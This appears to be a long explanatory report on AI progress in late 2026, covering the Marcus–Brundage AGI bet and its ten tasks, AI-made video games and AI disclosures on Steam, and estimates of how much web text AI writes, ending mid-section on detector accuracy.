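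Marcus's acceptance therefore shows only that he puts the probability below 91%. He and Brundage added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's strong confidence. At the GITEX technology summit in Dubai in December 2026, Marcus said that AGI would not arrive in 2027, according to Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026).

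Both men have also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result determines only who chooses the charities. Brundage still needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, because he is risking control of $20,000 for a chance to direct $22,000.

Someone who is 91% confident that at least eight of ten tasks will succeed has to be confident about almost all of them. If every task had the same chance of success and the results were independent, each would need a chance of about 89%. If the tasks all succeeded or failed together, each would need a chance of 91%.

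### The ten tasks in late 2026

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as ones we might expect ordinary adults to do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The right-hand column gives an estimate of each task's status, not a ruling by the panel.

| Task | Human level | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand a new film | Ordinary adult | Plausible but not demonstrated |
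| Understand a new novel | Ordinary adult | Plausible but not demonstrated |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Ordinary adult | Plausible, with factual errors the main obstacle |
| Learn almost any new video game | Ordinary adult | Partly demonstrated |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Expert | Plausible, with invented cases the main obstacle |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Partly demonstrated |
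| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Top of the field | Not demonstrated |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Top of the field | Not demonstrated |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Top of the field | Arguable, on the strength of mathematics |
| Formalise published proofs | Top of the field | Probably met |

**Films and novels.** The film task became harder between 2022 and 2024. The Musk offer required an accurate account of what was going on. The later bet also requires the AI to know when to laugh, follow plot twists and summarise the film without spoilers or inventions. The AI must not have seen the film or read reviews of it. A judge could test the laughing by asking the AI to mark the moments when a cinema audience would laugh, then comparing these with a real audience's laughter. The novel task has similar conditions, and the questions must go beyond the literal text in ways that are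 clear to ordinary readers. Both tasks look feasible, since current models can take in a whole novel at once and discuss it fluently, but doing this "reliably" is harder than discussing one book well.

**Obituaries and legal briefs.** An amendment to the terms requires biographies and obituaries to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, which is more than most adults could manage. They must also contain no obvious hallucinations, meaning claims with no basis in reliable sources. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's launch page gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. That is a general rate, but if 4.2% of individual claims were wrong, an obituary with 40 claims would have only about an 18% chance of containing no error. A developer could reduce the risk by having the system check every claim against its sources.

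Checking should be easier still for legal briefs, which must not cite invented cases. Software can look up each case in a database before anyone files the brief, and adding this step would fit easily within ten person-weeks. But a real case may not support the argument, and the judges would also have to find the brief cogent and persuasive.

The video game bet requires an AI to master the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. The closest evidence is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. Forrester notes that Astra wrote its own software libraries during play to solve unfamiliar environments. But those environments are turn-based and predictable, while "almost any new video game" includes fast action games, online games against people, and stories that take 40 hours to finish.

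**Code.** After testing Astra on every practical task they could think of, the reviewers at Latent Space described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". It also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, according to results that the AGI Society collected. But a capable engineer can still write bugs. One who averaged one mistake per 10,000 lines would produce a flawless program of that length only about 37% of the time. The judges will have to decide whether "bug-free" means literally perfect or as good as careful professional work. Most human experts would fail the literal standard too.

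**Books and screenplays.** The AI must write both fiction and non-fiction of Pulitzer calibre, with little or no human involvement. It doesn't have to win the prize, so the judges must assess quality without an agreed measure of "good", the same problem Steve Newman had with AI novels. Non-fiction is probably harder for AI than fiction, because the best of it often depends on months of interviews and archive work. A screenplay is easier to test than a book because it is much shorter and a panel could compare it with nominated scripts without knowing who wrote which. AI has not publicly met the standard for either books or screenplays.

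**Discoveries.** Mathematics provides the strongest evidence for this task. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. An internal OpenAI model had already produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few results in any science are more famous than these.

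The task requires "paradigm-shifting" scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement, and both conditions are open to argument. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof confirms what they expected, although the methods may turn out to matter more than the answer. Alpoge shares the credit, so the judges would need to know how much of the work he did.

AI has done worse when it had to choose its own research questions. R&D World describes a preprint in which AI agents worked as autonomous researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". The bet allows more than 300 times as much money per task, so this result doesn't show that AI can't do the task.

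**Proofs.** Formalising a proof means translating it from ordinary mathematical prose into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Marcus and Brundage made this task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI now has to formalise 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and must succeed with all of them. Each paper may rely only on theorems and definitions that are in existing formal libraries or can be connected to them with a limited amount of further reading.

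AI systems have formalised much harder proofs than a typical paper contains. Astra formalised and verified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was originally 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz. The remaining difficulty is consistency. A system that succeeded with 97% of papers would have only a 54% chance of getting all 20 right, and a 90% chance would require a success rate of about 99.5%. Someone also has to confirm that each formal theorem means the same as the original, because Lean checks only the proof. Even so, this is the task that AI has most clearly come close to completing, if it hasn't already.

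### Does the bet demand more than AGI?

Forrester reports that when Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, Marcus called the statement an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" and referred to the ten tasks. Marcus had already made a broader complaint with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, where they argue that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility.

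Several of these tasks are the basis for Forrester's complaint that Marcus has moved the threshold towards superintelligence. A commenter on the original bet made much the same point, noting that few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

To win, an AI must complete eight of the ten tasks, three of which are at the level of a major prize. An AI that matched ordinary adults on the four everyday tasks and experts on briefs and code would score six, and formalising proofs would bring it to seven. To reach eight, it would also have to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Hardly any human could pass this test, and an AI could match skilled people across most cognitive tasks and still fail it.

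The objection is therefore right about how difficult the tasks are, but that doesn't make the bet unfair. Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but not that a system that completed only seven would lack it. The tasks work better as a nearly sufficient test of generality than as a necessary one, so Marcus can't use a low score alone to show that Huang is wrong.

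Forrester set its own, much lower threshold for AGI in August 2025. Its definition requires software that learns new skills, collaborates and builds its own tools. At the lowest of four stages, the software only has to work within one domain under close supervision. Forrester concludes that Astra just qualifies, although it loses what it has learned at the end of a session.

### Who is ahead?

Marcus has not publicly given Astra a score out of ten. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) wrote that it would be "great to see" whether Astra could make progress on any of the tasks, and that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at one. He called the post very tentative and pointed out that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. He was impressed that Astra built explicit symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 environments,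 an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade, but said the key question was how robust that ability was.

His count of zero came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also counted only tasks that AI had completed, whereas the panel will ask which tasks are feasible. By the panel's standard, formalising proofs probably counts already, and several of the everyday and expert tasks could count after a few weeks of focused work.

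Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified, and the evidence so far fits that. If this continues, Brundage's most likely way to win is for AI to complete all six everyday and expert tasks as well as the proofs, and for the judges to be persuaded that a mathematical or scientific result counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery. The bet could then depend on what "paradigm-shifting" means and on how much help the AI had. If AI failed any one of the other seven tasks, Brundage would also need a prize-calibre book or screenplay.

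The recent record of forecasts favours Brundage. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public mostly underestimated it, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Barnett and Besiroglu also expected too little progress, and at this pace AI could improve a lot in a year.

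But fast progress alone doesn't justify Brundage's stakes, which require a 91% chance of winning to break even. That probability is hard to defend when one task has probably been met and he still needs at least one prize-level task. Even someone who thought the two men equally likely to win would expect to gain $9,000 by taking Marcus's side.

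## Can AI make video games by itself, and has it transformed the industry?

AI can probably make a short, simple game from a one-paragraph request, but as of August 2026 it apparently could not make a good long one alone. AI has transformed the supply of games. In October 2026, developers disclosed AI-generated content in about half of the new games on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, compared with 1.7% in January 2024. Most of the extra games have hardly any players, and a few hits still earn nearly all the money. The evidence on AI's effect on budgets, team sizes and jobs is much weaker.

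### Why a game is a hard test

Making a video game involves devising the rules, writing the code, drawing the characters, composing the music, writing the story, setting the difficulty and finding bugs, and all the parts have to fit together. A small change to one part can cause faults in others without producing an error message. For example, if a designer lets the hero jump slightly higher, the hero could clear a gate that should stay shut until the third level, the landing animation might no longer match the fall, and a villager might still say that nobody can reach the tower.

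Long games are harder to check because a single playthrough can take 20 hours and a mistake in the first hour may cause trouble only in the last. Developers already use generative AI to playtest games, write code and produce art, according to McFerran's *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (2026). An AI playtester can find some problems, such as a door that won't open or a fight that no player could survive.

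It is much harder for software to discover whether the fight is fun. A proof checker can confirm a proof, and a test suite can confirm that a program adds up a bill correctly, so a laboratory can train a model on millions of attempts without asking anyone's opinion. Fun has no automatic check, so the developer has to ask people, who are slow and expensive and disagree with each other. Measurable substitutes, such as the number of hours people play, could reward a game for being compulsive. Fun also depends on what players have seen before. Most of the people who want last year's best puzzle game already own it, but a perfect copy would still score well on almost any checklist.

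The bet between Marcus and Brundage is about AI learning to play games, which is a different test from making them. A player gets constant feedback from the game, while a designer has to predict how strangers will react to a game that doesn't exist yet.

### What would count as a game made by AI

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) contains the most ambitious written criteria, and takes many of its questions from the forecasting site Manifold. It gives a 75% probability that by the end of 2027 AI systems will be able to make "AA-quality" games autonomously (AA is the industry's term for mid-budget). The sample prompt is for a complete card-battling game set in a dystopian future where humans and robots are at war. From that prompt alone, the AI has to handle the design, mechanics, graphics, sound and code. The game must have a coherent plot and professional graphics, be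 largely free of bugs, and be playable from start to finish.

They give a 70% probability to AI making AAA games, the industry's most expensive kind, by the end of 2029. They put the work involved at the equivalent of hundreds to thousands of person-years of software development at 2020 productivity. This forecast allows more human involvement than the mid-budget one, which rules out any human intervention in the creative process. People may give the AI feedback or broad suggestions, as long as their involvement is extremely limited and mostly non-technical.

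In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, set two much easier milestones for the end of that year. In both, the AI gets a one-paragraph prompt and a computing budget of about what a person would charge for the same work.

| Forecast | What the AI must make | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, low bar | A two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that still find buyers on Steam | End of 2026 | About 80% |
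| Cotra, high bar | A ten-hour text adventure as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen* | End of 2026 | About 20% |
| Ren and Khoja, mid-budget | A complete game of AA quality | End of 2027 | 75% |
| Ren and Khoja, top-budget | A game of AAA quality | End of 2029 | 70% |

A visual novel tells a story through text and mostly still pictures, with choices for the player to make. It has no running or jumping and little to balance, so it suits language models better than almost any other kind of game. Cotra's high bar is a much bigger step up than the extra eight hours alone would make it. In *Counterfeit Monkey*, the player solves puzzles by removing letters from the names of objects to turn them into different objects. To match it, an AI would have to invent an idea that good and make it work with hundreds of things a player might try.

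Cotra's criteria are easier to apply than Ren and Khoja's because they name particular games for comparison and let Cotra herself decide whether the high bar has been met. The drawback is that this decision depends on one person's taste. Ren and Khoja appoint no judge, so two people could play the same game and disagree about whether it was "AA-quality". They also set no limit on cost, and they ask for well-designed mechanics without saying how many players have to enjoy them.

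Cotra reviewed her forecasts in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Both models judged that AI had probably met the low bar, citing visual novels on Steam that their developers advertise as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspected that most of those developers had done more than write one paragraph, but she thought a good general-purpose agent could probably meet her strict criteria. Both models judged that AI had clearly not met the high bar.

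Overall, she judged AI to be slightly ahead of her expectations in game design. She also warned that she had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. This caveat is relevant to games, since a studio rarely starts with a brief as clear as "better than *Long Live the Queen*".

### Building a game with coding agents

There are two technical routes to an AI-made game. In the first, an AI agent works much as a small studio does and produces an ordinary program:

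1. The agent expands the prompt into a design, with rules, characters, levels and a story.
2. It writes code for a game engine such as Unity or Godot, which already handles common jobs like drawing 3D scenes and detecting when two objects collide.
3. It uses other AI models to make pictures, 3D shapes, music and voices, and imports them into the engine.
4. It runs the game, reads the error messages, looks at screenshots and tries to play.
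5. It fixes what it finds and runs the game again, perhaps hundreds of times.

The finished game doesn't need AI to run. It follows the same rules every time, it can save a player's progress, and a human programmer can open the files and change them. The agent's main difficulty is keeping a large project consistent. It may draw a character with a scar in one scene and without it in the next, or write a new inventory system because it has lost track of the old one. It can repair many of these faults if it detects them.

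OpenAI's video of GPT-6 Astra building a 3D game shows that this route can produce something that works, but not how many attempts failed or whether anyone would want to keep playing after the first hour. The visual novels that Fable and Sol found are better evidence in that the public can buy them, but the main evidence of how they were made is their developers' advertising.

It is also hard to say how much a person contributed. Suppose a developer asks an AI for 40 versions of every portrait, keeps the best one and throws away any chapter that bores him. He is judging what is good, which is the hardest part to check with software. But if he never draws a line or writes a sentence, he could still honestly advertise the game as entirely AI-made. For a convincing demonstration, developers would publish the original prompt, every later human instruction, the computing cost and the number of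 discarded attempts, and have players who didn't know the game's origin rate it alongside games by people.

### Generating a game frame by frame

The second route replaces the game engine with a world model, which here means a neural network that generates an interactive scene frame by frame in response to the user's actions. The user supplies a description or a picture, and the model produces a first image. It then predicts each new image from the recent ones and whatever key the user is pressing. Starling Lab (2026) contrasts this with reconstructing a real place from many photographs, since the world model makes up the surroundings as the user explores. Because nobody writes a rule that walls are solid, a wall stops the player only if the model predicts that it will.

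Early world models retained little of what they had generated. In late 2024, Decart's Oasis imitated *Minecraft*, but it lost the player's location and created a new world whenever the player looked straight up at the sky (Willison, 2024). Google's GameNGen ran in real time but could produce only *Doom*. Google DeepMind's Genie 2 could start from any picture, but it was too slow for live play and retained things out of view for only about ten seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025).

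Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, ran live at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for minutes, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. The public version, which Google opened to American subscribers in January 2026, limited each session to 60 seconds and required a $250-a-month subscription, as PetaPixel's *Google Unleashes Project Genie, Letting Users Create Virtual Worlds From Still Photos* (2026) reported. Google has since extended the limit to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

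Genie 4 followed in October 2026, and Google opened it to developers on 19 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026). It adds sound, including speech from characters, and lets users change the weather or introduce new objects by typing. Another Google model monitors the scene, plans events and checks that they have happened. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* puts the limit on continuous interaction at around a minute, less than Genie 3 now offers. It also lists other limitations: objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, and legible text often appears only if the user's original description included it.

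Viewers found examples of drift in Google's own launch videos. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists several from the forum Hacker News. A castle tower changed from square to round, a second castle appeared as the camera moved, and a motorcyclist gained a helmet that the prompt had specifically excluded. These were casual observations rather than a controlled test, but anyone can check them against the footage.

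Such errors matter more in a game than in a film, because a game depends on stored facts. A conventional engine records that a door is locked, that the player has 14 coins and that the sword is in the chest. These facts remain true while the player is elsewhere. Genie 4 has no permanent 3D world behind its pictures. It works from a rolling window of frames, and once a session ends the user can't return to it, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026). One of DeepMind's sample prompts asks for a ski run with coin-like targets to collect. A real game would also need to count the coins correctly and show the total, which is harder than drawing them, and the model is unreliable at producing new text.

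Speed and price are further obstacles. On a fast connection, Genie 4 takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key, a delay of 5 to 12 frames at 24 frames per second. That is tolerable for walking around a landscape but too slow for a game about jumping between moving platforms. 凤凰网 puts the cost of generation at about $6.05 a minute, or $363 an hour. At that rate, a 20-hour game would cost more than $7,000 per player, whereas an ordinary game runs on the player's own machine at almost no cost to the developer. Google's three paid tiers also limit a developer to two, five or ten sessions at once.

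One of Google's competitors is PixVerse, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba. In early 2026, The Information described PixVerse's real-time world model, R1, as a rival to Google's product. For now, Google recommends Genie 4 for trying out ideas, visualising spaces, and training robots and AI agents.

Coding agents are much closer than world models to producing a complete game. A hybrid might eventually do better than either, with ordinary code keeping track of the doors, coins and swords while a world model draws the scene. That would solve the memory problem but wouldn't lower the price.

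### How many new games use AI

Whether AI has transformed the industry depends on whether one measures the number of games, the money they earn, team size, production costs or the number of jobs. The number of games is the easiest to count because Valve, which owns Steam, has required developers since January 2024 to disclose AI-generated content on a game's store page.

A Reddit user calculated the 49.9% figure for October 2026 by tallying the AI labels in Steam's data for about 63,600 games released since January 2024. The share was 26.4% a year earlier, according to 松本 (2026), in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*.

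Three other counts give similar results. *Steam games with AI disclosures* comes from GaugeDB, an independent database that has checked the store pages of 141,649 games of all ages. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it, but Steam's slop problem is* gives totals from another database, SteamDB, up to the start of December. The most detailed study is *Three years of AI on Steam* by Sulka Haro, the chief executive of the studio Mainframe Industries, who writes as fragwyz. Haro checked all 53,597 games that Steam listed as released between July 2023 and July 2026. The yearly shares given below for his study come from GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games finds "60*.

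| Year of release | Reddit count | GaugeDB | SteamDB | Haro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13.2% | 11.2% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| 2025 | 24.0% | 20.1% | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| 2026 so far | 40.1% | 41.0% | 41.7% | 30.8% (to July) |

The counts differ partly because they cover different games. GaugeDB leaves out 9,368 games whose pages it can't read, including adult-only games that require a Steam account. But in every count, the share of games disclosing AI use rose by at least half each year. In July 2026, Haro suggested a scenario in which these games would reach about half of all releases in 2027 or 2028, but in the Reddit count they reached that share in October 2026.

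Games that disclose AI also account for most of the growth in releases. Haro found that AI-disclosing games rose from about 13 a month just before the disclosure rule to about 530 a month in mid-2026, while other games rose from about 1,030 to about 1,320. By that comparison, AI-disclosing games make up 64% of the increase, though the share ranges from 60% to 90% depending on the months he compares. The later SteamDB totals are at the top of that range. Steam had 11,145 more releases in the first 11 months of 2026 than in all of 2024, and 10,096 of the extra games, or 91%, disclosed AI.

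AI didn't necessarily cause 91% of the growth, because the label doesn't show which of these developers needed AI to release a game. Some would have released one anyway, using pictures from an online library. Others may have had an idea for years and lacked only an artist.

The smaller games site itch.io has had a similar surge. 松本 reports that new game pages rose from about 3,000 a day in early August 2026 to about 6,000 at the end of October, but downloads and purchases didn't double. When someone asked why pages had increased so fast, the site's official account invited them to guess.

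The number of releases also depends on what stores allow. In October a Valve representative told developers that the company was looking for ways to deal with low-quality games in Steam's festival of demos, but would rather improve the store than restrict who can sell there. If Valve charged a much higher fee to list a game, releases could fall sharply even if AI's abilities stayed the same.

### What the disclosures miss

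A disclosure shows that a developer used AI for a game, but not how much of the game AI made. In the Reddit count, 63% of disclosures mentioned art, 30% text or translation, 26% the store page or marketing, 21% music, 16% code and 7% voices. Some games fall into several of these categories. In 8% of cases, the developer had used AI only for the store page. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* quotes one such developer, who had generated the logos on the page and promised that the game itself would contain no AI art. Only 3% of disclosures described games that generate content with AI during play.

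The rules also leave out coding, the most important use of AI for judging whether it can make a game by itself. According to McFerran, since January 2026 developers have had to disclose AI-generated pictures and sound, but not AI coding tools. An agent could therefore write all of a game's code without the developer having to disclose it, if people made the art and music, while a single AI-generated painting would require a label even if the code were written by hand. The 49.9% is a reasonable guide to how many developers admit using AI for art or sound, but a poor guide to how much of the work AI does.

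The disclosures rely on developers' honesty, and developers have a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Some players refuse to buy games that use it, and artists have publicly shamed the developers who do. The objectors may be a minority. In a survey mentioned by GamesRadar+, 31% of Steam users had a problem with AI in games and 43% were fine with it. But losing even a small part of the audience would hurt most studios. Developers themselves seem to think the current rules are too weak, since nine in ten wanted fuller disclosure in a survey reported in *Major industry survey finds that, surprise surprise, 9/10 game devs think generative* (NewMaxx, 2026).

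Late disclosures also distort the trend. Haro used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to find when each label first appeared. Among AI-disclosing games with significant revenue, 22% added the label after release, in one case 20 months later. Many added it around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its rules. As a result, more games from 2024 carry an AI label today than did in 2024.

The reported 49.9% understates how many games contain any AI-generated material, because some use is hidden. It also includes games with only trivial uses of AI, so it is probably far higher than the share of games that AI mostly made.

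### Do people buy and play them?

Most new games on Steam fail whether or not they use AI. Haro estimates that the top 1% of games earn about 94% of the revenue and the top ten games earn about 62%. About 28% of games have no reviews, which suggests almost no sales. Among games with at least one review, the median game has earned about $300.

These are rough estimates. Steam doesn't publish sales, so Haro multiplied each game's review count by 30 to estimate the copies sold, then multiplied that by the price. A $10 game with 100 reviews would count as 3,000 sales and $30,000 in revenue, before discounts and Steam's 30% commission. The method can be badly wrong about any one game, but it is good enough to compare large groups.

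Games that disclose AI use do worse than others. In the Reddit count, 47% of 2026 releases with fewer than ten reviews disclosed AI, against 14% of those with at least 1,000. Part of this gap arises because games released in October disclose AI more often than games released in January and have had less time to collect reviews. Haro controlled for this by comparing games released in the same month. Games that disclosed AI reached 100 reviews only about 55% as often as the rest, and the gap hadn't narrowed in two years. This result contradicts GamesRadar+'s summary of the study, which was that games with AI are just as likely to fail as games without it.

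Players also like them slightly less. Among games with at least 50 reviews, the Reddit user found that those that disclosed AI averaged 77% positive reviews, compared with 83% for the others. Neither comparison proves that AI makes games worse, because beginners who can't afford an artist are especially likely to use AI art, and beginners' games tend to fail anyway.

Hits and flops differ in how they use AI. Haro read the AI disclosures of 138 hits (games with at least 1,000 reviews) and 400 randomly chosen flops (games with fewer than 50). AI art appeared in 72% of the flops' disclosures and 57% of the hits'. The hits' disclosures were three times as likely to mention AI voices (24% against 8%) or AI translation (18% against 6%). A plausible explanation is that successful studios use AI to add to games that people have already made good, while many of the flops consist of little besides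 generated pictures.

Games that disclose AI use have increased their share of sales from about 3–6% in 2024 to 10–27% in late 2025 and 2026. This is still less than their share of releases, and it rises and falls with a few hits. In a typical quarter, two games earned 45–79% of the revenue from games that disclosed AI use.

Professional studios built most of those hits and used AI for part of the work. Steam games that disclosed AI use earned $660 million in 2025, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year*, and the high earners included *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* and *Stellaris*. The 2026 list includes *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*. These sales show that a game can use AI and still sell, but not that players will pay for a game that AI designed.

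Most new releases on Steam attract few players. GamesRadar+ quotes figures from the research firm Alinea Analytics showing that 11,127 games, demos and add-ons appeared on Steam in one recent month, and that 83% of them never had more than ten people playing at the same time. This total includes products without AI. If AI had transformed what people play, its effects should appear among popular games, but so far they appear mainly among unpopular ones. Web content raises the same issue, because a count of AI-written pages doesn't show how many of them anyone reads.

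### Team sizes, budgets and jobs

The Steam counts don't show how many people worked on a game, what it cost or whether anybody lost a job, and they can't be used to infer any of this. The developer who generated his own logos because he wasn't an artist hadn't laid anyone off to do it. Thousands of tiny games could use AI art without replacing any paid illustrators, because their developers could never have afforded one. A large studio that stopped hiring junior artists would add only one game to the count.

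Judging by the disclosures, any job losses may be in voice acting and translation, the AI uses that distinguish the successful games. Studios often buy both from outside contractors, so if AI is replacing people there, actors and translators would have fewer assignments while the studios' own staff numbers stayed the same. PC Gamer calls AI translation a disaster for translators but doesn't say how many have lost work.

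Even published budgets are ambiguous evidence of AI's impact. A game that requires 1,000 person-years, which is within Ren and Khoja's range for AAA games, would cost $100 million if each person-year cost $100,000. If AI doubled everyone's productivity, the studio could make the same game for $50 million with half the people, or spend the same $100 million on a game twice as large to try to beat its rivals. In the second case, neither the budget nor the size of the team would change, although AI had transformed the work.

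Job losses alone don't show that AI has transformed the industry, because studios also cut staff when a game flops, when investors withdraw or when a larger company buys them. The best evidence would be a comparison of similar games a studio made before and after adopting AI, including how many person-years each one took and how much of the work went to contractors. Studios have little incentive to publish these figures, particularly while some of their customers are hostile to AI.

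Large games also take years to make, so development of most big 2026 releases began before the current AI agents existed. Haro points out that games made with the latest models are still in development. A solo developer can finish a visual novel in a few weeks and put it on Steam, which helps explain why AI's first effect has been on the number of releases. Its effect on large studios may not be clear until after Ren and Khoja's first deadline, at the end of 2027.

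## How much of the internet is written by AI, and what would a majority show?

By August 2026, about a quarter of the pages on the public web contained text that AI had generated or edited. AI wrote about half of new English-language articles. Whether AI has written "most of the internet" therefore depends on what one counts. A majority would show mainly that AI text is cheap to publish, and would reveal little about general intelligence. There is much less evidence on how much of this text people read.

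### What "most of the internet" could mean

AI's share of new web pages can pass 50% years before its share of all web pages does, because the total includes everything published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 human-written pages and gains 100 a year, half of them written by AI. After five years, AI has written 250 of the archive's 1,500 pages, or 17%.

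Web pages are also only part of the internet. Most studies draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. It largely misses text behind logins and paywalls, which includes much of social media. Evidence on other kinds of content is patchy. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) cites research finding that AI text grew sharply on Medium and Quora but slowly on Reddit. The music streaming service Deezer said in April 2025 that 18% of new uploads were entirely AI-generated (quoted in Gandon, 2026). Combining such figures into one share for the whole internet would require deciding how much weight to give each kind of content, such as forum posts and songs.

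The answer also depends on whether to count text that AI only helped write. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs of pages created in April 2025. The 74% includes every page with some AI-generated content, but only 2.5% of the pages were purely AI-written, while 71.7% mixed human and AI text.

It is unclear who proposed an AI-written majority of the internet as a test of AGI, and the researchers who measure AI text have other concerns. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) relate their work in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* to the "Dead Internet Theory", the idea that bots and their output have displaced people online. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, are interested in how AI text affects what the public reads and what future language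 models learn from.

### The main estimates

The most thorough estimate for the whole public web comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled pages in every language from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They found that AI's share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the later rate continued, AI's share would reach half towards the end of 2029.

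Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots for the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They found a much lower share of AI-written pages overall, but over a third among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

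The claim that AI writes half of the internet usually comes from the marketing firm Graphite, which counts only new articles and lists. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* classifies an article as AI-generated if most of it appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% of all pages in August 2026 AI-generated or AI-edited |
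| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Open Pangram; wrongly flags about 1% of human text | 10% of all pages in July 2026; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020–2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero; each wrongly flags 1.4–1.8% of human articles and misses 0.1–2.0% of AI ones | 49.9% of new articles in early 2026 mostly AI-generated |
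| Dolezal and colleagues | Monthly samples of new English pages, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3; no errors in tests on texts of over 50 words | About 35% of new websites by mid-2025 AI-generated or AI-assisted |
| Law | 900,000 new pages, April 2025 | Ahrefs' own | 74.2% contain some AI-generated content |
| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites, 2020–2026 | Binoculars on 15 pages per site; wrongly flags 0.12% of human sites and misses about 2% of AI ones, in tests with older models | 20.9% of sites from early 2026 mostly AI-generated |

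Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, then stayed near 50% from early 2025 to early 2026. Over the same period, Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages was rising faster than before. Part of the explanation for the difference is that adding new articles, about half of them AI-written, keeps raising AI's share of the total. Articles are also only one kind of page, and businesses may have started using AI for service pages and product descriptions later than publishers did for articles.

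Some older sites have changed too. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14% of them, the later pages looked markedly more like AI text. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change.

The studies disagree most about mixed authorship. Ahrefs found a mixture of human and AI text on most new pages, but in Graphite's study GPTZero labelled only 6.4% of articles as mixed, and Pangram labelled 1.9% as AI-assisted. The samples differ, but a gap this large probably comes mainly from how each detector defines a mixture. If someone asks a chatbot for an outline, writes the article herself and then has the chatbot tidy the grammar, there is no agreement on who wrote it. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, called the relationship between humans and AI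 "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy" in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Axios also notes that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block Common Crawl. Counts based on the archive may therefore understate the share of web content written by humans.

### Correcting a detector's count

Detectors look for statistical differences between human and AI writing. Pangram's detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples of both. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models, since AI text tends to be more predictable. This approach can misclassify famous human writing. For example, He and Govindan's method classified a website hosting the Bible as AI-generated, probably because language models have memorised so much of the Bible.

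Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it correctly flags. Specificity is the share of human texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The pages it flags are a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it got wrong:

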